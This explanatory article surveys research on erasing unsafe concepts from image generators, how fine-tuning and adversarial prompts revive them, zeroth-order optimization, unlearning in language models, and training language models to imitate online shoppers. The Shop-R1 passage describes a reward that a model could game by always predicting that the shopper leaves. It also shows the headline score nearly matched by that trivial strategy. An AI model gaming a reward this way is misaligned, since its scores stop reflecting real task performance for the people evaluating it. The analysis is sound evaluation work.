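People who download an image generator often fine-tune it on their own pictures to add a character or style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but AdvUnlearn trains the model only against changes to the prompt.

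*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) showed that harmless fine-tuning can undo an erasure. In one example, the researchers used a method called MACE to erase cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After fine-tuning, cars reappeared even when the prompt asked for an airplane. In another experiment, they erased ten celebrities and found 12% resurgence after only 20 training steps on 250 images.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), who developed a defence called ResAlign, tested AdvUnlearn in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned models for 200 steps on harmless images from either DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB, then measured how often sexual prompts from I2P produced images that NudeNet flagged.

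| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The original model's rate was 36.0%, so fine-tuning on DiffusionDB removed most of AdvUnlearn's protection. It also left AdvUnlearn less safe than ESD, although AdvUnlearn had been safer before fine-tuning. Robustness to adversarial prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave after users adapt it.

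ResAlign simulates fine-tuning while erasing unsafe content from a model, and penalizes any return of that content. Li and colleagues vary the simulated data and settings so that the protection doesn't depend on one kind of fine-tuning. The protection weakens when the fine-tuning images include unsafe ones. They doubt that any method could fully prevent this, because someone can always teach a capable model the concept again.

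How easily a concept returns also depends on the concept and on which weights the erasure changed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 50 images were enough to restore the concept of golf balls after ESD-u erased it. Van Gogh's style did not return after erasure with ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers. According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-u and can easily reverse its changes.

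### Newer defences and newer image models

Zhang has since worked on a defence that can be added to a model after erasing. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *The Dual Power of Interpretable Token Embeddings*, studies what remains of a concept in token embeddings, the text encoder's continuous inputs. The first author is Siyi Chen of the University of Michigan, and the second is Zhang, by then at Amazon. The team found that a concept-erased model still connects the concept with mixtures of related words. After ESD had erased garbage trucks, for example, the remaining associations included "dumpster" and "landfill".

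Their defence, SubDefense, collects the directions that these mixtures point in as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then removes the part of every token embedding $v$ that lies along them:

$$v_{\mathrm{def}}=v-V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}v$$

Removing 100 directions from ESD's nudity-erased model cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 51.11% to 4.56%. The CLIP score fell only from 30.13 to 29.58, though FID worsened from 18.23 to 19.20. SubDefense also helped STEREO, which already had adversarial training, cutting the success rate of the team's own attack from 21.67% to 6.67%.

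SubDefense was much less effective against the continuous-input attack that had worked against AdvUnlearn, reducing its success rate only from 85.11% to 75.67% of prompts. Removing more directions reduced the rate to 8.89%, but image quality declines more sharply when more than 100 are removed. Chen and colleagues present SubDefense as an addition to robust erasing rather than a replacement, and their main tests again use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

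Other groups have found ways to get results like AdvUnlearn's with less computation. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) keeps ESD's objective but changes how training chooses its starting noise. The change cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 76.35% to 23.28%, close to AdvUnlearn's figure. The success rate of Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't need the model's weights, fell less, from 45.68% to 35.55%.

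Like AdvUnlearn, Farashah and colleagues' method, TEA, trains the text encoder, but it doesn't search for attacks during training. It pairs each prompt containing the concept with a similar harmless one and trains the encoder until a second network can't identify which kind of prompt the encoder's output came from. Training takes about five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA's average attack success rate was 1.14%, about the same as AdvUnlearn's, and its CLIP score was higher, at 30.72.

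TEA also works on newer model designs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the average success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%, while the other two defences tested left it at about 25%. The encoders trained for that model also reduced the rate on FLUX.1-dev without further training. There is no comparable evidence for AdvUnlearn. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the original papers and official code of 22 earlier erasing methods, and found support for AdvUnlearn only on the first generation of Stable Diffusion.

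Their own defence, CeFlune, finds the parts of a network that respond most to a concept and retrains only those. They ran it on five families of models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. On average, the five attacks they used succeeded less often against CeFlune than against the other erasing methods they compared. One of these attacks changes the noise from which the picture starts, rather than the prompt. It revived erased concepts in all eight existing methods that Li and colleagues tested. Training on adversarial prompts doesn't directly address this weakness.

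## Research on optimization, language models and shopping agents

Zhang's attack and defence for image generators both need access to the model's weights. An earlier paper, *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), studied how to protect an image classifier when its owner keeps the weights private and the defender can only send it pictures and read its answers. Zhang is the first of seven authors, and the ICLR conference selected the paper as a spotlight, which had an acceptance rate of 5%.

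### Defending a classifier from the outside

The defence places a denoiser, a network that cleans up noisy pictures, in front of the classifier. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs each copy through the denoiser and the classifier, and takes the most common label. Earlier researchers had proved that this label stays the same as long as an attacker's change to the picture is smaller than a limit the defender can calculate for each picture.

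The denoiser is trained to produce a cleaned picture that looks like the original and gets the same label from the classifier. To train it to preserve the label, the defender has to know how small changes in the cleaned picture affect the classifier's output. A defender who has the classifier's weights can compute this directly, while one who doesn't has to estimate it from the outputs, using zeroth-order optimization.

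Take the function $f(x,y)=x^2+3y$ at the point (1, 2), and suppose that its formula is hidden. Three evaluations, with a step of 0.01, are enough to estimate both slopes:

| Point | Value of $f$ | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 7 | |
| (1.01, 2) | 7.0201 | 0.0201 / 0.01 = 2.01 in $x$ |
| (1, 2.01) | 7.03 | 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 in $y$ |

The true slopes are 2 and 3. The small error in the first comes from the curve of $x^2$, and it shrinks with the step. For a function $\ell$ of $d$ variables, the same estimate is

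$$\hat\nabla\ell(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\ell(w+\mu e_i)-\ell(w)}{\mu}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the step and $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th variable. This takes $d+1$ evaluations. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so a single estimate for a single picture would take 3,073 queries.

Another method uses fewer queries by changing all $d$ numbers at once in a random direction and averaging the results over $q$ such directions. But the variance of this estimate grows in proportion to $d/q$, so using fewer directions makes it noisier. With 192 random directions, the defended classifier labelled only 44.81% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 71.80% when the defender had access to the weights.

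Zhang and colleagues therefore reduced $d$ by adding an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the cleaned picture to 192 numbers and a decoder network rebuilds it. They treated the decoder and the classifier as one closed box with 192 inputs. The denoiser and encoder belong to the defender, who can compute their slopes exactly, so the defender has to estimate only 192 slopes, one-sixteenth of the original number.

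The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof rules out any successful attack up to a given size, here 0.25. Size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Access to the classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
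| Denoiser | Full | 71.80% | 51.74% |
| Denoiser, random directions | Queries only | 44.81% | 19.16% |
| With autoencoder, random directions | Queries only | 63.13% | 45.69% |
| With autoencoder, one variable at a time | Queries only | 72.23% | 54.87% |
| With autoencoder | Full | 75.97% | 59.12% |

Most of the improvement comes from the autoencoder. The final version outperforms the denoiser trained with full access, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the autoencoder also smooths the pictures and helps when the defender has the weights too. The protection weakens against larger changes, and certified accuracy falls to 16.37% at a size of 0.75.

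The method is also slow. One pass through the training pictures took about 29 minutes, versus one minute for the full-access version, so the scheduled 600 passes would take about 12 days on one graphics card. Compression also reduces accuracy more on larger pictures. On STL-10, whose pictures have nine times as many pixels, the defended classifier labelled 45.67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 53.36% for the denoiser trained with full access.

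### Training a network without backpropagation

*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), presented at ICLR in 2024, trains a neural network from scratch by estimating slopes for its weights, whereas the 2022 defence estimates them for a picture. Zhang is listed second of ten authors but is joint first author with Aochuan Chen.

Developers normally train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers and calculates how the error changes with each weight in one pass. Every step of the calculation must be accessible and differentiable. This requirement isn't met if, for example, the network has to work with a physics simulator that returns only results, or runs on a chip that doesn't support backpropagation.

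The amount of computation is a much bigger problem for weights than for pictures. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards, with 270,000 weights. Changing one weight at a time would still take about 270,000 evaluations per update. Random directions would allow fewer, but in tests on small networks they gave much lower accuracy even with the same number of evaluations. They were also slower, because each direction changes every weight. For a network of 12,610 weights, one update took about 40 seconds with random directions and 16 seconds when changing one weight at a time.

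DeepZero reduces the number of evaluations through sparsity, estimating slopes for only a small share of the weights at a time. Before training, the team scores each weight by estimating how much removing it would disturb the network's gradients. These scores determine what share of each layer to train. The program then randomly picks that share of weights from each layer, updates them, and regularly picks new ones. At 90% sparsity, each update covers about 27,000 weights.

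The method keeps all the weights in the network and updates most of them at some point during training. This matters because permanently removing weights reduces accuracy. When the team removed 95% of ResNet-20's weights and trained the rest by backpropagation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85%, compared with about 93% when they removed 10%.

Changing one weight at a time also speeds up training in two ways. The output of the layers before the changed weight stays the same, so the program can reuse it, which halves the training time. The evaluations are independent, so several graphics cards can share them.

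DeepZero reached 86.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best result then published for training without gradients. Ordinary training reached 93% on a lightly pruned network, so DeepZero is about six percentage points behind and makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The lightly pruned network is a close substitute for the full network, whose result Chen and colleagues show only in a graph. They also write that DeepZero beats ordinary training of a network with 90% of its weights removed, but this is doubtful because their appendix gives 88.55% for such a network, which is higher than DeepZero's best figure.

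Even with these savings, a pass through the data took at least an hour, or more than two days for the full 50 passes. Chen and colleagues say they don't expect the method to train networks of every size. It is more useful where backpropagation isn't available. In one test, they trained a network of 56,898 weights to correct a coarse simulation of fluid flowing around a rod, using only the simulator's outputs. Its corrections were better than those of a network trained on stored simulation data, but worse than those from ordinary training with a differentiable simulator.

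DeepZero also improved on the 2022 defence. The team first trained the denoiser alone in the ordinary way, then used zeroth-order optimization to adjust only its last layer. They did not use an autoencoder, which would have blurred the picture. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet categories, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 63.60% to 86.02%, and certified accuracy from 52.80% to 76.61%, with the same number of queries per estimate.

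Fine-tuning a language model is easier for zeroth-order methods than training from scratch. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers had fine-tuned one using a single random direction per update, given a good pretrained model and a carefully written prompt. Zeroth-order methods are attractive because they need less memory than backpropagation, which has to store the intermediate results of every layer. Zhang was fifth of 13 authors on a 2024 benchmark paper comparing such methods, which, according to Zhang's CV, covered five families of language models.

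### Unlearning in language models

Zhang's two papers on language-model unlearning are about removing particular knowledge from a model that writes text. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights. Yimeng Zhang is the third of its eight authors, and Yihua Zhang is the second. Ordinary optimizers use only the slopes, while a second-order optimizer also estimates how quickly each slope is changing and adjusts the size of each step accordingly.

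The team trained a model on facts about invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They used an existing unlearning method that raises the model's error on the unwanted facts and keeps it low on the others. With an ordinary optimizer, the method reduced accuracy on the unwanted facts from 85.25% to 72.75%. With a second-order optimizer, it reduced accuracy to 10.25%. Accuracy on the facts to be kept was then 72.25%, about four points lower than with the ordinary optimizer. However, the model answered one question about an invented author with a row of brackets instead of a coherent answer.

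Odd answers like this can reveal that developers have altered a model. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026), on which Zhang is third of five authors, describes a classifier trained to tell from a language model's responses or internal activity whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten material. The team warns that someone who detects unlearning could try to reconstruct what the developers removed.

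### Finding moments in video and placing faces in pictures

At Intel, Zhang worked on finding the moment in a long video that matches a sentence, such as the few seconds in which someone opens a door. Zhang is the first of five authors of the resulting paper, presented at the CVPR conference in 2023.

To save computation, Zhang and colleagues sampled frames at regular intervals and processed them as separate pictures. This loses information about movement, so they added "prompts" to compensate. These prompts are patterns of numbers rather than written instructions, with some added to the pixels of the sampled frames and others supplied alongside the sentence. Training adjusts the patterns while the rest of the model stays fixed, and the same patterns are then used for every new video. The technique resembles an adversarial attack, except that it searches for changes to the input that help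 the model instead of making it fail.

ID-Patch, from the ByteDance internship, generates group pictures of chosen people. Zhang is the first of eight authors, and the paper appeared at CVPR in 2025. Earlier systems sometimes gave one person another's face, which is known as identity leakage. ID-Patch ties each identity to a position by turning the person's facial features into a small visual patch and placing it in a guide image where that person should appear. According to Zhang's CV, the user needs to mark only one point per person, while other methods need an outline or a box around the head. Zhang and colleagues report that ID-Patch runs seven times faster than OMG, a rival system that generates the picture in stages.

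### Imitating online shoppers

Zhang's two papers with Amazon train language models to behave like people shopping online. Companies could use such a model to try out a page design before showing it to customers. The simulated shopper should hesitate, search badly and give up as often as real people do, whereas an ordinary shopping assistant succeeds if it finds the right product.

*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 52,137 real shopping sessions. Zhang is the first of its 17 authors. The model sees a simplified text version of each page visited so far, along with the shopper's earlier actions, and has to predict the next action, which can be searching for something, clicking on something or leaving the site. It also writes a sentence explaining the choice.

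Training has two stages. The model first learns to copy the recorded actions, together with explanations that another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for them. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries out answers and a formula scores them. An answer earns points as follows:

- 0.5 for being in the required format
- 0.3 for the right type of action
- 0.2 for filling in the details that a click or search requires, such as the name of a button
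- up to about 1,000 for getting the main detail right, meaning the button's name or the search text

The last item depends on how closely the wording matches the record, and is zero below a set threshold. It is so large because a model could otherwise score easy points by always leaving the site, an action with no details to get right. The model also gets a small bonus for being confident in its explanation, but a confident explanation can be false, and none of the paper's accuracy measures tests whether the explanations match what shoppers were thinking.

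The main result is that Shop-R1 predicted 27.72% of actions exactly, compared with 16.76% after the copying stage alone. Zhang and colleagues present this as a relative improvement of over 65%. Converting their percentages into numbers of test cases shows where it came from:

| Real action | Test cases | Correct after copying | Correct with Shop-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 690 | 34 | 51 |
| Search | 677 | 26 | 51 |
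| Leave the site | 512 | 255 | 419 |

About four-fifths of the improvement comes from predicting when shoppers leave. A program that always predicted leaving would get 512 of the 1,879 cases right, or 27.25%, almost the same score as Shop-R1. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model imitates shoppers. When the team removed the large reward for details, the score was still 27.83%, although the model mostly predicted leaving. Better evidence for Shop-R1 is that it correctly predicted nearly twice as many searches, though still only 51 of 677.

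Real shoppers look at pictures, which Shop-R1 can't process. *See, Think, Act* (Zhang, Gesi and colleagues, 2025) added a screenshot of the current page and trained a model that handles both images and text. Zhang is the first of 13 authors. They used OPeRA, a public collection of 692 sessions from 51 people, in which the possible actions are typing, clicking and scrolling. The model predicted 44.57% of actions exactly with text and screenshots, 38.44% with text alone and 24.71% with screenshots alone. The gain from adding screenshots is meaningful because the text-only model would probably score only slightly better than always answering "scroll", since scrolls make up 36% of the test cases and have no direction to predict.

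Both papers test one action at a time, giving the model the real shopper's history up to that point. A simulator has to produce whole sessions, in which its earlier choices determine what it is shown next. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, tested whole sessions on data from a large East Asian marketplace, using versions of both methods built on a newer, smaller model.

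Shop-R1's simulated shoppers were too passive. Their sessions lasted 19.8 steps on average, compared with 13.5 for real users, but their click-through rate was 3.2%, compared with 9.1%. The *See, Think, Act* model came close to the real click-through rate, at 8.8%, but its purchase rate was 4.6%, compared with 13.5% for real users. Tang and colleagues attribute these gaps to training that rewards each step separately, which can't correct a session that is unrealistic as a whole.

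The researchers were comparing these methods with their own simulator, RecVerse, which learns from rewards for complete sessions. When human judges compared a real session with a simulated one, they found the real one more realistic 98% of the time if the simulation came from *See, Think, Act* and 74% of the time if it came from RecVerse.
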